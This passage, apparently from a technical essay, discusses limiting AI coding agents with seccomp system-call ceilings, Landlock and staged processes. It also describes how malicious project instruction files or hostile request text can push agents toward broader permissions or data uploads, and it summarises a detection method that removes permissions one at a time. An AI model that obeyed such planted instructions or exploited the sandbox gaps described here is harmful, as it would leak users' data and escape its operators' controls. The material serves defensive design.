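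If the analysis times out, the ceiling can also serve as the program's fixed list. A hostile author gains nothing by causing a timeout, because the same calls would have been allowed if the program had included them openly. A benign program loses the extra protection of its own list until the analysis finishes.

The 21 granted calls still let the program read any file within reach. Landlock can limit those reads to `expenses.csv` and the libraries the program loads. The program can also still reach any flaws in the kernel code that handles those calls. If the agent writes the program in Python instead, the interpreter's list is so broad that nearly all the restriction has to come from the ceiling.

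### Setting the ceiling

The ceiling is useful only if hostile material can't raise it. The simplest method is for the operator to write a few ceilings in advance, such as for local calculations, building and testing software, and installing packages. The software that runs the agent would choose one based on the user's request, before the agent reads any files or web pages. A language model could make finer distinctions, but hostile text in the request might influence its choice, as apparently happened with AgentBouncer's model.

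For tasks that recur, an operator could find the ceiling by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for checking the instruction files that coding agents read in a project. The method carries out a task with all the permissions a file requests, then repeats it with one removed. If the resulting code passes the same tests both times, the task did not need that permission, and the file is suspicious. In the evaluation, the method detected all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file.

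The permissions in these experiments mostly concern files, programs and network addresses. An operator could test groups of system calls in the same way, for example by removing all the networking calls and checking whether the task still succeeds. Calls that can replace each other, such as `execve` and `execveat`, would have to be removed together, or the ability they provide would wrongly look unnecessary. The acceptance tests must also come from someone other than the author of the instructions. Otherwise, a malicious file could make an upload a requirement for passing them.

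Some tasks need different ceilings for different steps. A coding agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests afterward. Because a process can't relax its seccomp filter, each step with a broader ceiling needs a new process, started from outside the agent's restricted shell. Sandlock can give each stage of a task its own limits and pass data from one stage to the next.

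Installing packages is the hardest step to limit with a system call allowlist. The installer must connect to the network, write files and start programs, so the allowlist has to include most of the calls that a malicious package would need. The sandbox then has to rely on rules about which servers the installer may contact and which folders it may change.
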